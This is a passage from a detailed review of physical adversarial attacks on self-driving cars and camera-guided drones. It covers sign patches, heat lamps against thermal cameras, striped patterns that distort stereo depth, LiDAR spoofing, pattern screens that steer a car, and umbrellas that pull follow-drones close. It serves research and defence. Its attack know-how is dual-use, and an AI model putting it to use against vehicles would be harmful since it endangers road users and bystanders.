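The team drove towards patched signs at 5 to 25 km/h and took measurements from 50 metres down to 15. Two research networks, YOLOv5 and a small CNN, misread or missed a 65 mph speed-limit sign in at least 96% of frames at every distance. They misread or missed a stop sign in at least 87% of frames beyond 35 metres, but in as few as 28% between 15 and 20 metres. Daylight also weakened the stop-sign attack, which did not reach 86% until about 20 minutes before sunset.

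Tsuruoka and colleagues then tested the sign recognition built into two 2024 cars, whose networks are undisclosed. In 20 approaches per car at 5 km/h, a Toyota Yaris failed to recognise a patched 30 km/h sign 60% of the time and a Nissan e-Note 75%. With an unpatched sign, they failed 5% and 10% of the time. With only 20 trials, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 78%. The result is still notable because earlier physical attacks on speed-limit signs had failed against commercial systems. The tests measured failures in the speed limit shown on the dashboard, which does not by itself change the car's speed.

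### Heat against thermal cameras

Some vehicles carry thermal cameras to detect people in darkness, fog or smoke. These cameras convert a wide range of temperatures into a limited range of brightness, a step called equalisation. Suppose a scene runs from 10 to 35 °C, with a person at 30 °C in front of a road at 15 °C. With a simple linear conversion, the person and the road differ by 60% of the brightness range. If someone adds a lamp at 160 °C, the scene spans 150 degrees instead of 25, and the person and the road differ by only 10% of the brightness range, so the person has much less contrast.

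*The Heat is On*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, measured a 50% drop in the average precision of pedestrian detection under attack. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed pedestrians in as many as 100% of cases. Disturbing the thermal camera's automatic calibration, which corrects uneven heat readings, could also make a false obstacle appear after a delay. Attempts to create false obstacles succeeded 91% of the time, and the obstacles persisted for minutes after the attack ended.

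An attacker can trick a thermal camera with equipment as simple as a heat lamp, without touching the camera, according to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*. But in the threat model of *The Heat is On*, the attacker knows how the camera processes its images and controls the heat source's temperature, position, shape and timing.

### Repeating stripes and stereo depth

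A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, so an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images. The difference, in pixels, is the disparity, and

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity,

where the focal length is also in pixels and the baseline is the distance between the lenses. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, a car with a disparity of 7 pixels is 700 × 0.12 / 7 = 12 metres away.

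To find the disparity, a simple matching program takes a small window from the left image and compares it with windows along the same row of the right image. It chooses the shift with the smallest total difference in brightness. Suppose the back of the car carries vertical stripes that repeat every three pixels, with brightness values 9, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1 and so on. For a window containing 9, 1, 1, 9, the comparison gives:

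| Shift in pixels | Total difference | Depth in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 24 | 14.0 |
| 7 (correct) | 0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 24 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 24 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.4 |

Depths of 21, 12 and 8.4 metres fit the stripes equally well. In a real camera, the pixels sample the stripes at slightly different points in the two images, and calibration shifts the images to line them up. These effects can make a wrong match score better than the right one. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the estimated depth. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The formula helps explain why the errors can be lopsided. In the example, three pixels too few add 9 metres to the depth, but three too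 many remove only 3.6.

Neural networks for stereo depth compare learned features instead of raw brightness. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), convolutional designs typically run both images through feature layers with the same weights and build a three-dimensional "cost volume", which records how well the features match at each possible shift. Other designs use transformers. Repeated stripes tend to produce repeated features, so the correct shift can remain ambiguous. A network can also use the car's edges and surroundings to resolve this ambiguity.

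Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three such networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch. PSMNet is convolutional, while UniMatch uses a transformer. They also tested two classical matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), a second commercial camera (the Intel RealSense D435) and SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the sensors, algorithms and AI models in the study share an underlying weakness.

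In the driving test, a projector cast a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. An attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The attack was also demonstrated in the CARLA simulator at up to 40 km/h. An attacker needs a projector or another way to put the pattern in view, but no access to the target car. The pattern can be small, and fences with regular stripes can cause the same error by accident. Unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind, and a car could brake too late if an obstacle appears farther away than it is.

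Earlier work confused depth estimation in other ways. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone two lights at a stereo camera, which matched them as a single object and reported a false obstacle nearby (see the section on drones for similar attacks). *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that flat pictures that look three-dimensional to people also fool leading depth networks, including stereo ones. Two correctly matched views would reveal that a picture is flat, so these networks probably rely partly on what scenes usually look like. *DepthVanish* (2025) noted that attacks on stereo systems had mostly been digital and white-box, which makes the 2026 braking test a significant step.

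### False and missing LiDAR points

In a LiDAR spoofing attack, an attacker sends the sensor false echoes. The sensor measures distance by timing a light pulse's trip out and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds means a surface 15 metres away, and a false echo after 67 nanoseconds creates a point at 10 metres. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres, and the attacker needs many points in the right directions to imitate an object. Detectors such as PointPillars run a CNN over the grid of LiDAR points, so a cluster with roughly the size and density of a pedestrian can produce a false detection.

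Object-removal attacks use false echoes to hide real objects. Many LiDARs keep only the strongest echo from each pulse, and driving software often discards points that seem too close to the sensor. A strong false echo timed to look very close can replace the genuine one, and the software then discards the false point, leaving a gap where the object should be.

In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, eight of which spoofed LiDAR with lasers or similar signals. Some made false objects appear and others hid real ones. Attackers use a laser or a source of electromagnetic interference, and LiDAR attacks generally assume detailed knowledge of the target. Attackers can avoid the problem of timing these signals by using physical objects. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which detectors classified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles.

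### Whether several sensors prevent deception

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one representation of the surroundings. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then matches the resulting bounding boxes. Early fusion merges raw data or low-level features before detection. Engineers often argue that fusion makes deception impractical because an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once.

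How well sensor fusion protects against attacks depends partly on how the vehicle resolves disagreements between its sensors. Suppose an attack fools the camera 60% of the time and the LiDAR 20% of the time, independently. If the vehicle accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, an attack that makes a false object appear succeeds 12% of the time. An attack that hides a real object succeeds whenever either sensor misses it, 68% of the time. If the vehicle accepts a detection from either sensor, the two figures swap. Real systems combine evidence in more complicated ways, but they have the same trade-off between missing real objects and detecting false ones.

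Fusion helps only where another sensor measures the same thing. LiDAR and radar can confirm that a pedestrian is ahead, but, as Domeke and colleagues point out, they may not recover the content of a sign, the colour of a traffic light or the position of lane markings. They therefore do little to counter attacks on signs, although a stored map of speed limits could expose some errors.

Khan and colleagues count 16 papers that propose fusion-based defences, often without evidence that those defences would stop the attack in question. Only seven of the 48 studies tested attacks on fusion, and three of those interfered with a single type of sensor. In the attacks on thermal cameras, heat reduced the average precision of two models that fused visible and thermal images by 45%, not much less than the 50% drop for pedestrian detection from thermal images. A second sensor may add little protection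 if the network has learned to depend heavily on the first.

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, exploits the fact that a camera doesn't measure distance directly. A box in a camera image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. The attacker adds false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real object, so the LiDAR data still match the camera's box even though the distance is wrong. For example, a car 20 metres away would look 80% as wide and high at 25 metres. If the box for the false position has the same centre as the camera's box, the two overlap by 0.64, enough to pass a matching threshold of 0.5. At 40 metres the overlap would be 0.25, which would fail. Such a check can therefore limit the false distance but doesn't rule out the attack. Gupta and Passerone report that the original study covered three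 LiDAR-only designs and five models that fuse camera and LiDAR data in three different ways. The attacker needs LiDAR-spoofing equipment but does not have to alter the camera image.

A single object can also mislead several sensors. Its shape affects both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects laser pulses, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise any signals. Cao and colleagues (2021), whose work both surveys cover, 3D-printed objects to fool camera and LiDAR together. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which objects disrupted camera, LiDAR and radar at once. The attacker has to design such an object, often with knowledge of the target networks, and leave it in the vehicle's path. The main argument for fusion relies on sensors making independent errors, which they don't when one object can affect them all.

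Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that sends separate false signals to the camera and the LiDAR. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector, PointPillars, reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. The paper calls PointPillars a fusion model in the experiment but elsewhere describes it as a network that processes LiDAR points. The result is therefore weak evidence about fusion, because the false LiDAR points alone may have been enough to cause the detection.

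The simulation also left out the hardware. Khan and colleagues assume an attacker 10 to 100 metres away, with a line of sight, an infrared projector and equipment for spoofing LiDAR. The attacker would have to know roughly how the camera and LiDAR are aligned and keep the false signals within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 50 km/h, a car moves 69 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, enough for the two sensors to place a false pedestrian in different positions. Car cameras also have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector would need far more power. Using several sensors makes this kind of attack much harder, but an attacker who can use a single misleading object avoids most of these difficulties.

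## When a wrong detection makes a car act wrongly

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No attacker was involved. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away, but the car did not brake for her. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, explains why in its accident report.

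The software predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated an object of unknown class as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

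| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
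| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. The woman was about 50 metres ahead when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop. By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, she was about 22 metres ahead.

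Another rule then held back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this rule because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in such cases the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking at full force. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for removing a second employee from each car.

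Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

The crash shows that a car can fail to react to an object it has detected. An attacker who could make software like this keep changing an object's class would not need to hide the object. The crash is not evidence about camera networks, though, because the recorded classes came from radar and LiDAR.

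### Between the detector and the brakes

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next. A common type, the Kalman filter, predicts where a known object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the measurement is. If the tracker predicts a car at 20 metres, the detector places it at 19 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 19.7 metres. If the detector misses the car, the tracker can carry on with its prediction for a while, typically less than three seconds. At 20 frames per second, an attacker may therefore have to hide an object for up to 60 frames in a row. Many trackers also wait for several matching detections before they report a new object, which filters out brief false ones.

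The planner then determines whether the object matters. A parked lorry labelled as a bus is still an obstacle to avoid, and a missed car two lanes away may have no effect. A detailed map, like the one Uber's test car had of its route, can supply a sign that the camera missed, but it can't show a pedestrian. Finally, braking rules like Uber's set how certain and urgent a hazard must be before the car reacts.

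These stages make the timing of an error important. A car that first detects a stop sign from 30 metres away can still stop comfortably from city speeds, so an attack on the sign has to keep working until the car is too close to stop.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop sign detection make a car run the sign. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then removed detections at the same rates in a driving simulator, where a Kalman tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and a speed controller from openpilot drove the car. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. But none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in ten runs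 at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2, an old detector, could not find even an ordinary stop sign beyond about 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the ordinary sign, calculated the same way, was 66.4%.

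Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sizes at which the sign appears to the camera, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had not considered the rest of the car. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) surveyed 63 works on attacks and defences and found that only 16 had measured the effect on the whole driving system.

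### Three attacks against four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, examined the question in four cars on sale, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five models but doesn't identify the four it tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

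The team chose three hiding attacks that had transferred between networks in their inventors' physical tests. These were RP2, the method behind the 2017 stop-sign stickers, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers with the inventors' advice. It designed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because an attacker would not have the commercial networks.

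Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The team tested each one three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Designed on YOLOv5: pairings fooled | Designed on Faster R-CNN: pairings fooled |
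|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the only car that recognised both kinds of sign, but neither could hide a speed limit sign from it. FTE failed in every combination, although it had the best record on research networks and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' tests.

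Three runs are too few to determine the success rate of any one combination. If all three succeed, the true rate could still be as low as about 29%, and if all three fail, it could be as high as about 71%. All 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed, which is much stronger evidence that these patterns rarely transfer. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four.

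### Cars that remember signs

The researchers noticed that the cars' displays depended on more than what their cameras currently detected. They parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, took it away and waited for up to a minute. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four models responded as if the sign were still there. For example, a newly detected speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot. The fourth model, which recognised only stop signs, did not retain the sign.

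Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object after a few seconds without a detection, but these cars kept the sign and its location until they had passed it. This is a sensible way to display speed limits, which take effect at the sign. Nothing indicates that manufacturers intended it as a security measure.

Spatial memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that the result of each chance is independent of the others:

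- A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance works overall with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.
- An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance works overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The hiding attack's per-frame success rate is nine times higher, yet the appearing attack is almost twice as likely to affect what the car displays. This comparison assumes, for illustration, that the ten chances are independent. Successive frames look much alike, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. If all ten chances always had the same result, the overall rates would be 90% and 10% again. Real cases lie somewhere between that and full independence.

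If a car replaces its stored reading with each new one, an attack that makes the network confuse one sign with another, such as two different speed limits, has to work when the car is close to the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. The team did not test which rule each car uses.

### Scoring the whole approach

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the distance d over which a network normally detects the sign into n segments, and measure the attack's per-frame success rate fᵢ in each segment i. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, it has m = d/(v·t) chances to do so. Then

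SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n) and SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n),

where Π means that the terms for all the segments are multiplied together. One segment with a low success rate is enough to ruin a hiding attack. When the team tested FTE against the network used to design it, the attack hid the stop sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

| Hiding attack, tested on the network used to design it | Average per-frame success | SysHA |
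|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six other research networks, the attacks had an average per-frame success rate of 39.1% and an average SysHA of 12.6%, which is closer to the 6.67% measured on the commercial cars. SIB also has an appearing version, which worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version against the network used to design it. Its SysAA was still 87.6%, compared with a SysHA of 45.1% for the hiding version. On the six other networks, the SysAA was 64.2% and the SysHA was 12.4%.

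The measures depend heavily on the storage time t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. Over 30 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h), a storage time of one second gives the car about two chances to detect the object, and a hiding attack with 90% success at each would work 79% of the time. With a storage time of 0.05 seconds, the car has about 45 chances, and the attack would work less than 1% of the time. The published values are averages over storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second, so they are more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one would work in a given car.

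Spatial memory also can't fully explain the results from the four cars. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore describe memory as one potential major factor. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the patterns never fooled the commercial networks, but the dashboard display doesn't show whether that happened or memory masked a network's error.

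### Attacks on cars that react

The commercial tests measured what appeared on a dashboard. In 2026, several teams measured how an attack affects a car's movement, mostly in simulators. In the most ambitious of these studies, *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a car to a destination chosen by the attacker.

In their scenario, the attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the target. A screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle shows one of five patterns, each optimised to make the target steer at a certain angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera measures the target's position and direction. Software calculates how far the target is from the attacker's route and how much its direction differs from the route's, then shows the pattern that best corrects both errors. A single pattern doesn't have to work perfectly, because the next one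 can compensate.

The team tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. TCP uses a CNN to process its camera images. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which combines images and text to choose its path. The team counted an attack as successful if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination.

| Intersections on the attacker's route | TCP | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
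| 1 | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 2 | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

For these results, the attacker knew the network's weights. Sun and colleagues also tested patterns designed on one version of TCP against two others, on four routes, and the car covered 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. All the versions have the same type of CNN at their core, so this was an easy case of transfer. The attack failed on one route because of heavy rain and the reflection of a low sun. The team compared the hijacked car with normal driving, but not with a car following a vehicle with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the patterns and how much from a tendency to follow the vehicle ahead.

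The physical test was much more limited. A small model car drove indoors behind another that carried a phone, and the phone showed a preset sequence of patterns. The rear car had instructions to go straight. In one room, the "left" pattern turned its wheels an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the "right" pattern turned them 13.1 degrees to the right. This shows that a displayed pattern can steer a real camera-driven machine, but the team didn't try to guide the car to a destination.

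In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker falsifies data that cars share with each other about their surroundings. In CARLA, a false report that a nearby vehicle had moved into the target's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h. Reports that falsely placed a stopped vehicle outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The projected pattern in the stereo-camera tests also caused needless braking.

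Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small CNN-steered cars moving at one to two metres per second. False lane lines projected onto the floor caused large steering errors without slowing the car's computer. Iteratively altering pixels also disturbed the steering, but the calculations slowed the car's processing, which a runtime monitor could detect. In most of the attacks, the attacker had already broken into the car's software and so could have changed the steering commands directly.

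Other results show how easily a poor measure can mislead. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on recorded drives, where the scene doesn't react to the car. Across many drives, a patch raised one planner's rate of dangerous near-collisions from 4.9% to 22.8%. But on a single drive, a patch of random texture scored a "100% success rate" against another planner without changing its collision rate. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked vision-language-action models in closed-loop tests and found that some types of incident became rarer under attack. The cars were already driving badly in those scenarios, and a disturbance sometimes replaced one failure with another. In February, before these studies appeared, *AD²* (2026) noted that researchers had done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end driving systems.

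### Malicious use on public roads

News coverage and research up to early December 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case of someone maliciously using an adversarial pattern against a car on a public road. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. If a sticker made a car miss a sign, investigators would have to find the sticker and test it on the car's software to tell the attack from an ordinary error.

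People interfere with driverless cars by simpler means than adversarial patterns. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stops Waymo taxis by pulling in front of them, then surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. The cars stay put because their software treats cones as marking areas they must not enter. The perception system detects the cones correctly, and the man exploits the planning rule. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 2026) reports around 30 incidents since September and says police were unsure whether they could charge him. Someone who only wants to stop a driverless car has little reason to design an adversarial pattern. Such patterns would be more useful to an attacker who wants the car to keep moving and make a mistake, ideally without leaving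 obvious evidence.

### Exaggerated danger or accidental protection

These results could mean that per-frame scores have exaggerated the danger. Attacks with high scores never made a simulated car run a stop sign, and most of them had no effect on commercial cars. Some scores counted frames in which the detector would have missed even an ordinary sign. Cars also have many chances to recover from an error, and drivers can still see the sign.

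The other reading is that features designed for other purposes happen to protect commercial cars, and that attackers can learn to work around them. The researchers who found no stop-sign violations in 2023 produced many once they accounted for braking distance. In a later study, they found spatial memory using only a parked car and a sign. They had borrowed or rented their cars, and an attacker could do the same and try patterns in an empty car park until one worked. Tsuruoka and colleagues' retroreflective patches have since hidden a speed limit from two commercial cars on most approaches.

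The first reading fits the evidence for hiding attacks when the attacker designs a pattern on a public detector and never tests it on the target car. It is much less convincing when the attacker can experiment with the same model, since one of the four cars missed its stop sign every time under two different attacks. It also has little bearing on false signs, which spatial memory would preserve. The 64.2% system-level rate for appearing attacks comes from research networks and a formula, and the team did not test appearing attacks on any of the four cars.

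## Drones that follow people and avoid obstacles

Most patterns designed using public neural networks had no effect on the four commercial cars. Some consumer drones that follow a person are easier to mislead, because they use the size of a single bounding box in the image to judge their distance from the person.

The user selects a person on the controller's screen, and the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each later frame, a tracking network searches for the best match to the template and outputs a box around it with a confidence score. If the confidence is high enough, the drone turns and moves to keep the box in the middle of the picture and at its original size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping the box at a constant size as the most common way for real systems to control distance.

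The method relies on a simple relation:

box height = focal length × person's height / distance,

where the box height and focal length are in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall has a box 170 pixels high at 10 metres. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves forward to restore it.

If the tracker reports only half the true height, the box at 10 metres is 85 pixels high, as if the person were 20 metres away. The drone advances until the reported height is 170 pixels again. The true height is then 340 pixels, so the drone is 5 metres away. In general, if the tracker reports a fraction r of the true height, a drone set to hold a distance d₀ settles at r × d₀.

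### An umbrella that pulls the drone closer

Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, exploited this weakness with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, hiding most of their body. The tracker then locks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone approaches. An attacker could then catch the drone with a net gun, knock it down or use a second attack that works only at short range.

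If r stays constant, the drone stops before it is within arm's reach. It keeps advancing only while r is smaller than d/d₀, where d is its current distance and d₀ is its starting distance. If it starts at 10 metres, r has to be below 0.5 at 5 metres and below 0.05 at half a metre. The team therefore optimised some patterns over simulated views from shorter and shorter distances, which it calls progressive distance-pulling. As the drone approaches, its camera resolves finer parts of such a pattern and the tracker's box covers a smaller share of the umbrella.

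The team designed patterns against four tracking networks: three CNN versions of SiamRPN, built on AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet, and a transformer called MixFormer. In digital tests, the team averaged the attack's success over a range of limits on box size and confidence. The progressive patterns scored 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person being followed. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the scores fell to 34.0% and 12.6%. These scores compare box areas, but the drone's distance from the person depends on the height of the box. A box with half the area but the same shape is 71% as high, so it would bring a drone from 10 metres to about 7, not 5.

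For the white-box physical tests, the team built its own drone but did not fly it. Someone carried it forward from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres until the box returned to its original size. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, roughly the range of a net gun, in every run, but this is a weak test because some runs started within that range. The two progressive patterns tested, one for MixFormer and one for the ResNet tracker, brought the drone within half a metre, close enough for a collision, in all seven runs. The four patterns without the progressive design never brought it that close.

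Seven successes in seven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%. Because the drone was carried, the tests also left out its momentum and any safety limits its flight software might impose.

### Three commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing which networks they used.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crashed |
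|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 8 of 10 |

The only umbrella that worked on these drones carried the MixFormer pattern without the progressive design. That pattern looks somewhat like a standing person. If a tracker locks onto a printed figure half a metre high instead of a person 1.7 metres tall, the formula gives a final distance of 3.5 metres for a drone that starts at 12 metres, but only 0.6 metres for one that starts at 2 metres. This difference may partly explain why only the two smaller drones crashed. Xie and colleagues suspect that those drones also lack some of the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle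 sensors.

The patterns designed on CNNs failed against all three drones. Xie and colleagues suggest that patterns designed on transformers transfer better, but one successful umbrella is weak evidence for a general rule. It also does not show whether the drones use CNNs.

A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so covering the body was not enough to attract the drones. The successful pattern resembles a small person, so a picture of one would have been a more informative control. With only ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

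### Range, angle and whether people notice

When Xie and colleagues filmed the umbrellas with a 4K phone camera, the patterns worked well up to 20 metres and had some effect at 30 to 40. Consumer drones typically follow people from within 20 metres, but police drones can operate from much farther away. The team cites a model with a 65× zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres, but did not test anything comparable.

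The holder also has to aim the umbrella. In simulations, an aiming error of up to about 10 degrees had little effect, but an error of 30 degrees greatly weakened the attack. In the flights, crouching behind the umbrella seemed to help.

To find out whether the umbrella would attract attention, the team surveyed 200 people in the United States. Participants first watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day; 116 did not notice the umbrella, and 19 paid it special attention. They then compared the patterned umbrella with eight ordinary ones. It tied for third most eye-catching, and ten people chose it as the most suspicious. The survey suggests that someone could carry the umbrella through a crowd without attracting much attention, but it is weaker evidence about the attack itself, in which a person crouches and points the umbrella at a drone.

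### False obstacles

A drone's obstacle avoidance can override its pilot, so an attacker who creates a false obstacle gains some control over where the drone goes. *DoubleStar*, the 2021 attack that shines two lights at a stereo camera, showed this on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2.

Suppose the two lights are 1 metre apart and 4 metres from a camera whose lenses are 0.12 metres apart. Each light is aimed at a different lens and looks brighter in that lens's image. If the beams cross, the software can match the two bright spots as one object and calculate a depth of

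4 × 0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 0.43 metres.

Reflections inside the lenses can cause a similar error, even when the lights are outside the camera's view. The weakness extends beyond one maker's software. Three neural networks for stereo depth, including the convolutional PSMNet, falsely detected a nearby obstacle when the team added two bright patches to a stereo image pair.

The Phantom reacted to obstacles closer than 6 metres. The attack could make it detect a false obstacle from up to 13 metres away at night and about 7 metres in daylight. In ordinary flight, the drone stopped and hovered while its pilot was still pushing it forward. In follow mode, two powerful torches made it drift off course, and small movements of the lights made it shake. The longest ranges were achieved with bulkier equipment, a pair of projectors with zoom lenses.

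Later attacks have needed less light or none at all. The repeating patterns described in the section on cameras and LiDAR cause similar errors in stereo depth. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) falsifies the drone's position and leaves the camera alone. It targets a learned navigation policy that combines a depth image with the drone's relative position and heading. The attacker must estimate the depth image, then try many false values until one would make the policy steer into an obstacle. The basic version assumes that no other software limits the false values, so it represents the attacker's best case.

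### Patches seen from above

Drones also detect vehicles on the ground, and a patterned roof might hide a car from them. The pattern has to work at a very small size in the image, where fine details blur together. With a focal length of 711 pixels, a pattern 2 metres wide spans 71 pixels from a height of 20 metres and 24 pixels from 60 metres. If the camera looks at the roof from 70 degrees off vertical, the pattern also shrinks to about a third of its length in one direction.

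*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of height by digitally adding patches to car roofs in drone photographs. The attacks were white-box, and the table gives each detector's average precision.

| Detector | No patch, all heights | Patch, 50 m | Patch, 70 m | Patch, 90 m |
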